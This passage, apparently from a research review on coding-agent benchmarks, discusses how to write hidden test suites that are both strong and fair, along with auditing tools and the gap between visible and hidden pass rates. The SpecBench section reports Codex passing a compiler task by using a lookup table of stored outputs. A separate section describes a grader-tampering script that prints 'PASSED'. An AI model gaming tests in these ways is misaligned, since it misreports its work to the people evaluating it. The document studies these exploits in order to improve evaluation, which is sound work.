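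Another limit on applying the result to benchmarks is that the model that wrote the functions never saw the rules. For example, one function limits a number to a range, and the rules require it to raise an error if the lower limit is above the upper one. Haeri and Ghelichi count a function without this check as faulty, but in a benchmark it would have failed a hidden test of an unstated requirement. Their study shows that tests can be strong and accurate when the test writer has the document that defines correctness, but the tests are fair only if the agent has that document too.

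Strength and fairness conflict when the test writer has to guess what a request requires. In another experiment, Sonnet derived its own rules from the vague requests. Tests based on these rules caught 47% of the faulty functions and rejected no correct ones. When the prompt asked for rules about errors and boundary cases, the tests caught all of the faulty functions but rejected 33% of the correct ones. One test wrongly treated the Roman numeral "iv" as invalid because it was lowercase.

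### Copying the reference solution

Test writers may copy the reference solution even when they have the specification. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 291 tasks from 13 Python repositories. Each task consisted of a single requirement, the repository and a reference solution. The agents had to write checks for the requirement and inputs to run them on, and were told to treat the requirement, not the reference, as the standard.

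The benchmark ran the checks on the reference solution, on a version that broke the requirement, and on at least one alternative that satisfied it. The broken versions were hard to catch because each had passed the original tests. The benchmark counted checks as faithful if they rejected the broken version and accepted the other solutions.

| Model | Rejected the broken version | Rejected a version that satisfied the requirement | Faithful |
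|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. On another 11% to 22% of tasks, depending on the agent, the checks caught the fault but also rejected a version that satisfied the requirement. Catching more faults did not always come with more false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more faults than GLM-5.3 and raised more false alarms, but GLM-5.3 caught more faults than the other two agents and raised fewer false alarms.

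More inputs wouldn't have fixed most of the failures. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the fault, the checks written by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed roughly three quarters of the faults they had missed before. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks were the exception and caught about two thirds of the faults they had missed.

The false alarms need careful interpretation because each alternative program broke a neighbouring requirement of the same feature. A check that rejects such a program tests more than the single requirement the agent was given, but the rejection would be correct in a test suite for the whole feature.

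Another experiment gives clearer evidence of copying. On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues supplied the broken version as the reference, without telling the agents that it was broken. Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points. The agents' checks rejected the correct version in 12% to 41% of the tasks, up from 0% to 15%. When Claude Opus 5's checks disagreed with the reference, it nearly always treated the checks as wrong, and its detection rate fell from 66% to 33%. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the reference as wrong and still caught 78% of the faults, but its checks rejected the correct version in 29% of the tasks.

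### Strengthening a suite against a reference

Benchmark makers who strengthen a suite should expect this kind of copying whenever the model that writes the tests can read the reference solution. They might detect it by running the new tests on a correct solution with a different design. For `slugify`, a second solution that keeps only ASCII letters would expose the problem by failing the "Café" test. Running the tests on the reference won't reveal the copying, because the reference passes any test whose expected answer was copied from it.

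*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build backend services, uses a different safeguard. Its test-writing agent looks for tests that the current reference fails, so the expected answers can't be copied from the reference's output. They could still be made up, so a review agent decides which tests to keep. It filtered out 113 candidate tests when the makers assembled the final pool.

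Taking tests from the specification may not be enough for large tasks. In TestJack's preliminary step, an agent compares the specification with the official tests and writes new tests for whatever they miss, before it sees any submission. On three benchmarks, TestJack's full audit agreed with 49% of the rejections these tests produced, about the same as the 50% for SWE-ABS, which relies more on the reference. The audit can miss faults, so the other half aren't all false rejections. Still, if working from the specification fully solved the problem, one would expect TestJack's agreement rate to be visibly higher.

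*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends judging strengthened tests both by the wrong solutions they detect and by the correct alternatives they accept. It also points out that the share of correct patches the unfair tests would have rejected can't be determined from the count of 53 SWE-ABS tasks with such tests.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by running 82,579 patches for 619 tasks against tests written by 12 combinations of model and agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest share, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones. The stronger tests were less fair in that comparison, but not in every pair. Claude Opus 5's tests did better than Kimi K3's on both measures, rejecting 85.9% of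 the wrong patches compared with 80.2%, and accepting 66.8% of the correct ones compared with 40.6%.

Training can improve both measures at once. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of test writing, using two methods to choose the examples. The first kept examples whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference. The second kept examples whose tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. With the same amount of training data, the second method raised rejection of wrong patches from 59.0% to 64.4% and acceptance of correct ones from 44.0% to 50.3%.

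These figures count any patch that passes the official tests as correct, which is doubtful for some tasks. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34.3% of the supposedly correct patches. Lu and colleagues had screened out tasks with weak tests, but they kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, and TestJack judged 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE submissions it audited to be wrong. Some of the patches that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests seemed to reject wrongly were therefore probably incorrect.

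### Writing a longer specification

Benchmark makers can change the specification instead of the tests. If they added to the `slugify` specification that letters from every alphabet count as alphanumeric, "caf" would be a wrong answer, and the "Café" test would be fair and useful. Each added requirement shrinks *C*, so a fair suite can reject more programs.

SWE-Bench Pro does this on a large scale. Each problem statement includes added requirements that reflect the tests and the reference solution. For instance, if a test checks for an exact log message, the requirements include that message. An interface section gives the names, locations, inputs and outputs of new functions.

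One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The problem statement asks for Google Books as a backup source of book information. One requirement is to keep a record's existing source identifiers when adding new ones. The interface section lists a function called `fetch_google_book`, a name no agent could be expected to guess.

When Deng and colleagues gave agents only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to false rejections, since agents with less guidance write more varied solutions and the tests accept only a few of them.

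False rejections must explain much of the drop, given names like `fetch_google_book`. But the extra text also helps agents avoid real mistakes. Without the requirement about identifiers, an agent might overwrite existing data, and a test that caught this would correctly reject the solution. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show how many correct solutions the tests rejected.

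The added text also reduces what the agent has to work out. One of the Open Library requirements names a function, the file it belongs in and the method it must use to save its results, although Deng and colleagues write that the requirements don't prescribe an implementation. They acknowledge that the scores measure how well models implement detailed requests, not how well they resolve ambiguity. DeepSWE's makers chose shorter prompts.

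### The Git clone that wrote outside its repository

Jonathan Gabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, objects to making tasks fair by adding detail. Gabor asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of Git, the version control program. The clone passed some simple tests, but Gabor found four problems on closer inspection. Two broke explicit instructions, so new tests could fairly cover them, and one was a defensible design choice. The fourth let the clone commit and modify files outside the repository, which could damage unrelated files on the user's computer.

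The instructions didn't mention files outside the repository. Gabor writes that an auditor would call a test for writes to such files overly strict, because it would penalise the agent for violating a requirement nobody had stated. This follows from Du and colleagues' rule that a benchmark may hide test cases but not requirements. The obvious fix is to add a sentence to the instructions that forbids writing outside the repository.

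Gabor objects that if benchmark makers spell out every safeguard, side effect and edge case, the task tests only whether the agent can follow instructions and write the code. People who hire a software developer don't list every precaution, so an agent replacing the developer has to think of them itself. Benchmarks that list them all may therefore overstate how useful agents are in real work. Gabor recommends leaving out some requirements, especially those obvious to a human developer, to see which assumptions agents fail to make.

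Gabor also ran GPT-5.2-Codex on the task a few times. It did better than GPT-5 mini on average, but in 75% of the runs its program still allowed writes outside the repository. The runs were few and the models are about a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. But the objection doesn't depend on it. If the specification omits something the user needs, a perfectly strong and perfectly fair suite could still pass the dangerous program, because strength and fairness both measure agreement with the specification.

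One reply is that the test would be fair, because an agent can learn requirements from common convention as well as from the specification. By convention, a program that takes file paths from its user should not touch files it has no reason to use. Git itself refuses to add files from outside the repository. On this view, no competent developer would have written the program that GPT-5 mini wrote, so failing that program isn't a false rejection.

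That is persuasive for Git, but developers won't always agree on what is obvious. A reader of Gabor's post replied that a reasonable developer might leave this protection out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. A test writer can reduce the disagreement by testing only for the harm. A fair test would let the program either raise an error or silently skip the outside file, as long as the file stayed unchanged.

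*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to everyday requests, deliberately testing expectations that users leave unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files without backups. Few people would dispute that, but another example is more debatable. When a user with impaired vision asks for help setting up video calls, the benchmark checks whether the agent also turns on high contrast, larger fonts and voice guidance. Some users would welcome these changes, while others would want to be asked first.

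Rubrics can penalize a flaw less drastically than tests do. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, so a missing safeguard can lower a score without reducing it to zero. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to explore each repository and write criteria that any correct solution should be able to meet. A second model then reads each patch and marks the criteria it meets. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch that passed the tests outscored one that failed them on the same task about 83% of the time.

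The judge that applies these rubrics doesn't run the code, so it can miss failures that appear only at runtime. Among patches that passed the tests, those resembling the reference got higher scores, even though the agent that wrote the criteria knew nothing about the reference except its length. Gerek and colleagues checked the scores only against test results, which can't show whether a rubric would catch a missing safeguard that the tests don't check for. Human experts might choose better criteria, but they would still have to agree on which safeguards a developer should supply without being asked.

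Benchmark makers could instead keep disputed safeguards out of the main score and report them separately. People would still argue about which safeguards to include, but a poor choice would no longer cause an otherwise correct solution to fail. This seems the best option where competent developers disagree.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a study of security in AI-written code, suggests a way to make such a score more informative. An agent with no security requirements has to guess which safeguards apply and which of them the tests will check, so the study compares code that agents write with and without the requirements. An evaluator could do the same with the Git task by adding a sentence about outside files to the instructions in half of the runs. An agent that protects those files only when told to can write the safeguard but doesn't think of it unprompted,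 while one that fails either way may not be able to write it.

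## Writing and checking a hidden test suite

Benchmark makers are most likely to get a suite that is both strong and fair if they base each test on a stated requirement, then run the suite on solutions they know to be right or wrong. `slugify` is small enough to show every step. Suppose the agent starts with a file `slugs.py` in which `slugify` returns its input title unchanged, so the agent can see the function's name and location.

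### From requirements to tests

The test writer begins by splitting the specification into separate requirements, noting anything it leaves open, and choosing titles for each:

| Requirement | Titles that test it |
|---|---|
| The slug is in lower case | "HELLO" |
| Each run of non-alphanumeric characters becomes one hyphen | "A -- B", "snake_case" |
| No hyphen at either end | "(Hello)", "!!!" |
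| Left open: whether é is alphanumeric | "Café au lait" |

The writer should read this table in both directions. A submission can ignore any requirement that has no test, and a test that belongs to no requirement is probably unfair. The test that `slugify(None)` returns "untitled" fits in no row, so the writer should leave it out. The rest become four tests:

```python
from slugs import slugify

def test_lower_case():
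    assert slugify("HELLO") == "hello"

def test_runs():
    assert slugify("A -- B") == "a-b"
    assert slugify("snake_case") == "snake-case"

def test_ends():
    assert slugify("(Hello)") == "hello"
    assert slugify("!!!") == ""

def test_accents():
    assert slugify("Café au lait") in {"café-au-lait", "caf-au-lait"}
```

The tests import only the function that the specification names and check only its return value, so a submission doesn't need a helper called `_words`. The last test accepts either sense of "alphanumeric". In the narrow sense, é is not alphanumeric, so it and the space after it form a single run that becomes one hyphen. The test still rejects "caf--au-lait", which is wrong in both senses.

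A test can list the valid answers when there are only a few, but when there are many, it has to check what they have in common. In *Veritas*, a system in which agents write tests, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tell the agents to make each check as loose as possible while still telling correct solutions from wrong ones. For example, a test can check the type of an error and ignore its wording.

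### Running solutions with known answers

Next, the makers run the suite on a collection of solutions and compare the results with what they expect:

| Solution | Should | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `slugify_pattern`, the reference | pass | passes |
| `slugify_words` | pass | passes |
| A version that keeps only the letters a to z and digits | pass | passes |
| The untouched function | fail | fails all four tests |
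| A function that always returns an empty string | fail | fails all four tests |
| `slugify_each` | fail | fails on "A -- B" |
| `slugify_fixed` | fail | fails on every title |

The suite also kills the four mutants from the discussion of mutation testing.

The version limited to a to z is meant to catch expected answers copied from the reference. Copying can also hide a plain mistake in the reference. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of reviving old software with coding agents, warns that when a reference supplies its own expected answers, an error in it can survive indefinitely.

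Zhang and colleagues applied similar methods to the official tests of existing benchmarks, with two additions. They deleted one check at a time from a suite and saw whether any solution's result changed. If the `slugify` suite lost its "snake_case" line, the mutant that mishandles underscores would pass, so the line is needed. If no result changes, the check may duplicate another, or the collection may lack the kind of wrong solution the check is meant to catch.

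They also added a human check of every surprising result, because a planted fault may be harmless. They damaged reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged versions, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message.

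The suite should also give the same result each time it runs on the same solution. The four `slugify` tests always will, but a property-based test that generates new titles each time might catch a rare fault in one run and miss it in the next, unless the writer fixes the random seed. A few repeated runs will often miss this kind of inconsistency. A test that fails at random 10% of the time will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time and ten in a row 35% of the time.

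Running the do-nothing solution through the complete grading program can reveal faults outside the tests. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of model-written tests, excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Reading blind attempts

The known solutions contain only mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the makers can have agents attempt the task without seeing the tests, and read what they submit. Suppose that one agent submits this:

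```python
import re

def slugify(title):
    return re.sub(r"[^a-z]+", "-", title.lower()).strip("-")
```

It passes all four tests, but it turns "Top 10 Songs" into "top-songs". The suite missed this serious gap because none of its test titles contains a digit, and it still got a perfect mutation score because none of the mutants mishandled digits. Adding "Top 10 Songs" as a test title closes the gap.

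Suppose another agent passes everything except the "!!!" test, because it returns "untitled" when nothing is left of the title. Near-misses like this deserve the closest reading, since a single unfair test can cause one. Here the test is fair, because the rule covers every title. If several agents made the same choice, the makers might still add a sentence about this case to the specification.

Test writers can be too quick to blame the agent for a failure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 faults in the project's own tests, 24 of which rejected correct solutions. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. One sign of a faulty test was that separate attempts failed in the same way. It also helped to solve each case exactly as the specification instructs and check whether the result was accurate enough to pass.

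Failed attempts also reveal faults that a reader of the tests misses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, describes two audits. The first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. The second had a model read the failed runs of four agent configurations, and it flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. In a task from vuls, a security scanner, two configurations followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app". The test expects "Sample" because the reference solution strips the ending, but the instructions never mentioned doing so.

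### DeepSWE and the outside checks

Datacurve and Vetto, which sell data or evaluation work, have described how they check their test suites. Both have a commercial reason to look careful, so outside checks of their benchmarks are better evidence than their own descriptions.

Datacurve, which has also audited SWE-Bench Pro, released *DeepSWE* in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks written from scratch across 91 repositories, with hand-written tests of observable behaviour. Its documentation says that the tests accept any solution that behaves correctly, "regardless of internal symbol names or structure". The grader never uses the reference solution. Datacurve's reviewers look for "prompt-verifier bijection", which means that the tests check everything the prompt asks for and nothing else. They also review whether the tests allow for the range of valid solutions, and the company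 runs each suite three times.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran every reference solution against its own tests within a week of the release. The run took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 solutions failed. Kim reasoned that such a uniform result must have a single cause, and found that the audit's own set-up lacked software that the grader needs. After Kim installed it, four solutions still failed, even when each ran alone. Kim couldn't say whether the cause was a broken task, an unstable test or a change in the software that the task depends on.

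Datacurve released version 1.1 in June. As DeepSWE (2026) explains, the changes were as follows:

- The grader takes only the code that the agent has committed and tests it in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the environment.
- It reports the result of each test by name, so a test that didn't run shows up as missing.
- The repository opens on its main branch, with no later commits visible.
- Datacurve repaired dependencies that had changed and removed unstable tests from some tasks.

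The last change addresses two of Kim's three possible causes. Most scores moved by only a few points, but one configuration of Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

The fresh container matters because an agent can otherwise tamper with the tools that grade it. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that replaces the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", without editing any source code. The script got full marks from SWE-Bench Pro's original grader.

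In November, Zhang and colleagues ran the DeepSWE references again. Four fell short of full marks and three gave different results across three runs. The team attributed these failures to its own environment and set the seven tasks aside. In the remaining 106, it removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch. In 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. Some of the removed blocks may not have mattered. When the team removed single lines instead, many were comments or documentation. But TestJack's audit, which used a different method, also found many wrong patches among DeepSWE's passing submissions.

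Zhang and colleagues still call DeepSWE's tests the strongest official ones they examined. Even tests that completely match the requirements can be weak. DeepSWE's test of a compressed file, for instance, matched a requirement but checked only the file's size.

### Several test writers in ProgramBench Vetted

ProgramBench Vetted relies more on automation. For each program that agents must rebuild, Vetto has five models write tests in up to 15 independent attempts. Different models are likely to test different inputs. Every test must then pass on the original program, fail on a dummy program and give a stable result.

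Because there are so many writers, they inevitably test the same behaviour more than once. Agents get partial credit for the share of tests they pass, so ten versions of one test would count ten times. Vetto therefore removes tests that repeat others or that a broader test already covers.

Vetto then uses agents called judges to investigate the tests and the environment and write reports with evidence. When a judge finds a fault that looks repairable, another agent, called a doctor, makes a limited change and sends the task back to the same judge. If the task keeps failing, a human reviewer repairs it, gives the doctor instructions, or rejects the task. People also make the final decision on each task.

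The automatic checks do little to catch unfair tests. A test for the undiscoverable "xyzzy" rule would get through all of them, because the original program would pass it, the dummy would fail it, the result would be stable, and no other test would duplicate it. Only a judge or a person who asked how an agent could discover the rule would remove that test.

### Would any reasonable fix pass?

In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether the hidden tests were fair by asking their reviewers, "Would any reasonable fix for the bug pass the added tests?" SWE-sweep gives an agent a repository with many known bugs and asks it to find and fix them, without describing any. Its 4,068 bugs come from 100 repositories, and the hidden tests come from the pull requests that fixed the bugs.

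Three models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had to agree that the tests were fair, and the tests had to pass ten times in a row with the original fix. All three models approved the tests for 76% of the about 9,000 candidate bugs that had passed the automatic checks. Each model on its own approved between 80% and 88%. Lieret and colleagues accept that requiring all three to agree discards some good bugs.

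One rejected test, from the Python package installer pip, required the version string "git version 2.18.1" to be parsed as (2, 18), although (2, 18, 1) would be just as correct. The models also rejected a SciPy test that required the exact text of a new error message. But they accepted a NumPy test that required a particular type of error when code tries to change a read-only array, because a closely related function already raises that type.

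Four of the researchers then reviewed 50 randomly chosen bugs from the final benchmark. For every bug, at least three of the four considered the tests fair, and all four did for 47 of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 5% of the bugs in the benchmark (about 200) had unfair tests, there would still be about an 8% chance that a sample of 50 included none of them. The reviewers had also built the benchmark themselves. And they saw only bugs that the models had accepted, so their review can't be used to estimate how many bugs with fair tests the models rejected.

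The models and the reviewers could see the original fix, which may have made the choices in it seem like the only possible ones. Lieret and colleagues therefore gave an agent only the repository and the tests, and asked it to find support for everything the tests require. It succeeded for 87.6% of the bugs. They treat the other 12.4% as an upper limit on the share of problematic tests, since the agent may have overlooked some evidence. But it may also have accepted weak evidence, so the true share could be higher.

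More direct evidence comes from an agent's fixes. On 20 of the repositories, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one bug at a time, with the original issue reports and the line numbers to change. It fixed 87.3% of the bugs without seeing the tests, so at least that share of the suites must be passable.

### What automated auditors catch

Careful human review is slow. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing SWE-Bench Pro. Automated auditors are language models that read a task's specification, tests and reference solution, and sometimes the agents' attempts, then list suspected faults. They are cheap to run. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which audits 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15.

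To measure an auditor's accuracy, researchers need faults that somebody else has confirmed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently, and split them into 21 separate faults. The paper's auditor identified 14 of these exactly and three in part. People also checked 56 faults that the auditor had rated as serious in various benchmarks, and judged 73% of the reports fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. For 25 reports on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also read agents' attempts, the figures were 92% and 96%.

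When the auditor worked from the task alone, it flagged on average only 53% of the serious problems it found with access to the attempts. The researchers see this overlap as a sign that the cheaper, task-only audit is robust, but it could equally be a reason to run both audits.

Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success makes auditors look much better than they are. Suppose a `slugify` suite wrongly requires "untitled" for `None`, and an auditor complains that the suite doesn't test any titles with accents. The auditor has flagged a faulty task, but a maintainer who acted on the complaint would leave the unfair test in place. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces Task Verification Bench to measure the difference between flagging a faulty task and identifying its fault. It gives auditors the uncorrected versions of tasks whose faults the benchmark makers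 acknowledged when they released corrected versions.

Counting any flag as a correct detection overstated the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points. When the auditor, GPT-5.4 in Codex, had to name the right fault, it found 35% to 60% of them. Letting it run the tests could make its results worse, because it tended to blame its own code for a failure that the benchmark had caused. These are older models and newer ones may do better, but counting any flag would still overstate how many faults they find.

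Different auditors also flag different tasks. SPICE (Oliva and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to label each issue's clarity and test coverage. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), SPICE repeats the labelling several times and takes the consensus, and its labels agree with human ones on SWE-bench. PAIChecker looks for mismatches between an issue and its pull request. Wang, Xu and He report that, of 644 tasks both tools assessed, SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged only 78. If each had flagged that many tasks at random, they would have shared about 62. The tools look for different faults, so neither is necessarily wrong, but a task that one of them clears may still be faulty.

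The best way to settle a suspected fault in a test is to run a solution that should expose it. Zhang and colleagues used a model to audit the tests of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, and it reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. Most of the rejected reports described intended behaviour or exaggerated a minor problem, and few were invented. The team then turned 70 of the surviving reports into solutions and ran them through the official tests. This confirmed 36 reports and refuted two. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's environment.

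### Repair the test, repair the specification or drop the task

Once somebody has confirmed that a test is unfair, the makers have three options. Deleting the test that requires "untitled" for `None`, for example, is right if nobody cares what happens to missing titles. Adding the rule to the specification is right if the behaviour matters and stating it doesn't give away the solution. Dropping the whole task makes more sense when the unfair part can't be separated from the rest.

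Dan and colleagues allowed only the last two options for mismatches in SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers never edited a test to agree with the instructions. If the reference solution adds behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instructions have to state the behaviour but not how to implement it. For the vuls task, they added to the instructions that the program removes the ".app" ending. They dropped a task whose test passes a different type of argument from the one its instructions declare, because the error was in the test. They also dropped tasks whose tests check how the reference happens to be written, since including those details in the instructions would reveal the solution.

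In total they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. More than half of the repairs fixed problems in the grading set-up, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. The engineers also rejected the auditors' flags on 45 tasks, most often where the auditors had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

This policy protects the original tests from careless editing, but it helps little when those tests are too weak. In one task, the tests of a data cache cover only its error handling, so a cache that never stores anything passes. The engineers added one assertion but wrote no other new tests, and they dropped 33 tasks for this kind of fault. Thirty-three is probably too few, since Yu and colleagues' stronger tests had rejected patches that had passed the original tests in most of the Pro tasks they sampled, though some of those rejections may have been unfair.

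Dropping tasks can also make a benchmark easier. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top submissions solved, but 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved. Dropping every flagged task would remove most of the unsolved ones, including any that are hard but fair.

Any repair can create the opposite fault, so the makers have to check again for both false acceptance and false rejection. Loosening a test mainly risks false acceptance, as with the repaired pylint test that would allow a cache in `/tmp`, while adding or tightening a test mainly risks false rejection. Changing the specification can cause either fault, because it changes which solutions are correct. Suppose the makers settle the question of é by specifying that letters from every alphabet count as alphanumeric. The version of `slugify` that keeps only a to z is now wrong, but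 the unchanged `test_accents` still accepts it.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which builds artificial websites for training agents, counts a repair as successful only if it removes the fault without creating another critical one. By that standard, 90.5% of repairs to structural faults succeeded.

For SWE-Bench Pro, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, implemented the revised instructions. The team kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check of fairness, better than asking the person who wrote the revision whether it is clear. It doesn't measure the tests' strength, because it involves no wrong solutions. The team also confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but `slugify_fixed` would pass that check too.

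A suite that passes all these checks can still break without anyone editing it, because the outside software a task depends on keeps changing after release, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software*. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with continuous checks, like those software companies run on their own code. Rerunning the reference solution and a do-nothing solution takes little computing time and would at least show when a task has become impossible or trivial.

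## What withholding the tests measures

Some benchmarks give the agent one test suite to run while it works and keep a second suite for grading. The makers can then compare how much of each suite the submission passes:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A submission that passes every visible test and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. If both suites are sound, the gap estimates how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work. This matters to developers because many accept an agent's code when their own tests pass.

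Suppose the visible suite for `slugify` contains only the "Hello World" test, and the hidden suite uses the titles "HELLO", "snake_case", "(Hello)" and "A -- B". `slugify_pattern` passes both suites, so its gap is zero. `slugify_fixed` passes the visible test and none of the hidden ones, so its gap is 100 points. `slugify_each` fails only on "A -- B", so its gap is 25 points.

`slugify_fixed` is a cheat and `slugify_each` is an honest mistake, yet both have a positive gap. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, because honest mistakes produce the same result. A gap of zero can also mislead, since a function that always returns an empty string fails both suites and has no gap. Benchmark makers therefore need to report the two pass rates as well as the difference.

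### The hidden suite must not ask for more

The gap is a meaningful measure of reward hacking only if the hidden tests are fair, so Zhao and colleagues require that SpecBench's hidden tests add no requirements beyond those in the specification and the visible tests. In a benchmark that breaks this rule, the gap also includes failures caused by unfair tests.

Suppose an agent passes 100% of the visible tests and 80 of 100 hidden ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If 12 of the 20 failed tests require things the agent had no way to know, such as using "untitled" for a missing title, only 8 points of the gap come from faults in the submission. If the benchmark's makers delete the 12 unfair tests, the agent passes 80 of the remaining 88, and the gap falls to about 9 points.

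Unfair tests can also change which agent looks more honest. Say a second agent memorized the original project during training and passes all 12 unfair tests, but fails 14 fair ones. Its gap is 14 points and the first agent's is 20, so the second looks more honest. Without the unfair tests, the second agent's gap is about 16 points and the first agent's is 9.

The two suites also have to measure the same thing. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up KernelBench's programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of one program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The study counted a result as reward hacking if the visible speed improved and the hidden speed didn't, which happened in 73.8% of cases. Some of those were probably real exploits, such as programs specialised to a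 few input sizes. But if a program accounts for little of the training time, making it faster may not speed up training measurably, so the figure probably includes some legitimate speedups.

### SpecBench: features alone and features together

SpecBench, from May 2026, has 30 tasks in which agents build whole programs. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. Each visible test checks one feature, and hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test can combine all three in one query.

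Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden pass rates varied widely. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives about 27 points, and this is the growth of the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. A typical run's gap could grow much more slowly. The fit is also loose (R² = 0.21), so code size leaves most of the variation unexplained. Still, the worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000.

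Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger programs have many more interactions between features, and that a suite that tests features one at a time doesn't cover them. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 features form 4,950.

The most blatant exploit came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software that chose among the versions kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

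Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues accept that this isn't deliberate, but they still count it as reward hacking. That is consistent if the term covers any passing grade for work that doesn't do what was asked. That definition doesn't depend on motive, though, and an agent that tried hard to write a proper database and failed at the hardest part would have the same gap between its visible and hidden test scores.

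Lack of skill probably explains much of the gap. Models with lower scores on a general knowledge test had larger gaps. Adding combined tests to the visible suite had mixed results, though it should have closed the gap if agents had merely lacked a reason to make features work together. In one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the fall amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed in several others.

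SpecBench's premise is hard to verify. Every task has a reference implementation that passes both suites, which proves that the tests can be passed, but pylint-4551 also had a reference implementation that passed its tests. The compiler task shows how much scores depend on what the hidden suite contains. Of its 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues ran both suites on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

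Almost all of that 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted. The compiler passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combine features in valid programs. The tests with invalid programs are probably fair, since rejecting such programs is part of the C language. But the gap did not come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests, because the compiler's developers had instead used a well-known suite of more than 900 programs, all valid.

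Zhao and colleagues caution that a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct either. It shows only that the program handles the combinations the hidden suite covers.

### Pass or fail results are enough to steer an agent

Benchmark makers can hide a test's code and still let the agent see whether the test passes. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what agents do with that information. They asked two agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component from Microsoft's Fluent UI in Angular, a framework for web applications. The original program served as the specification. The agents had to deliver a library that other developers could reuse in their own applications.

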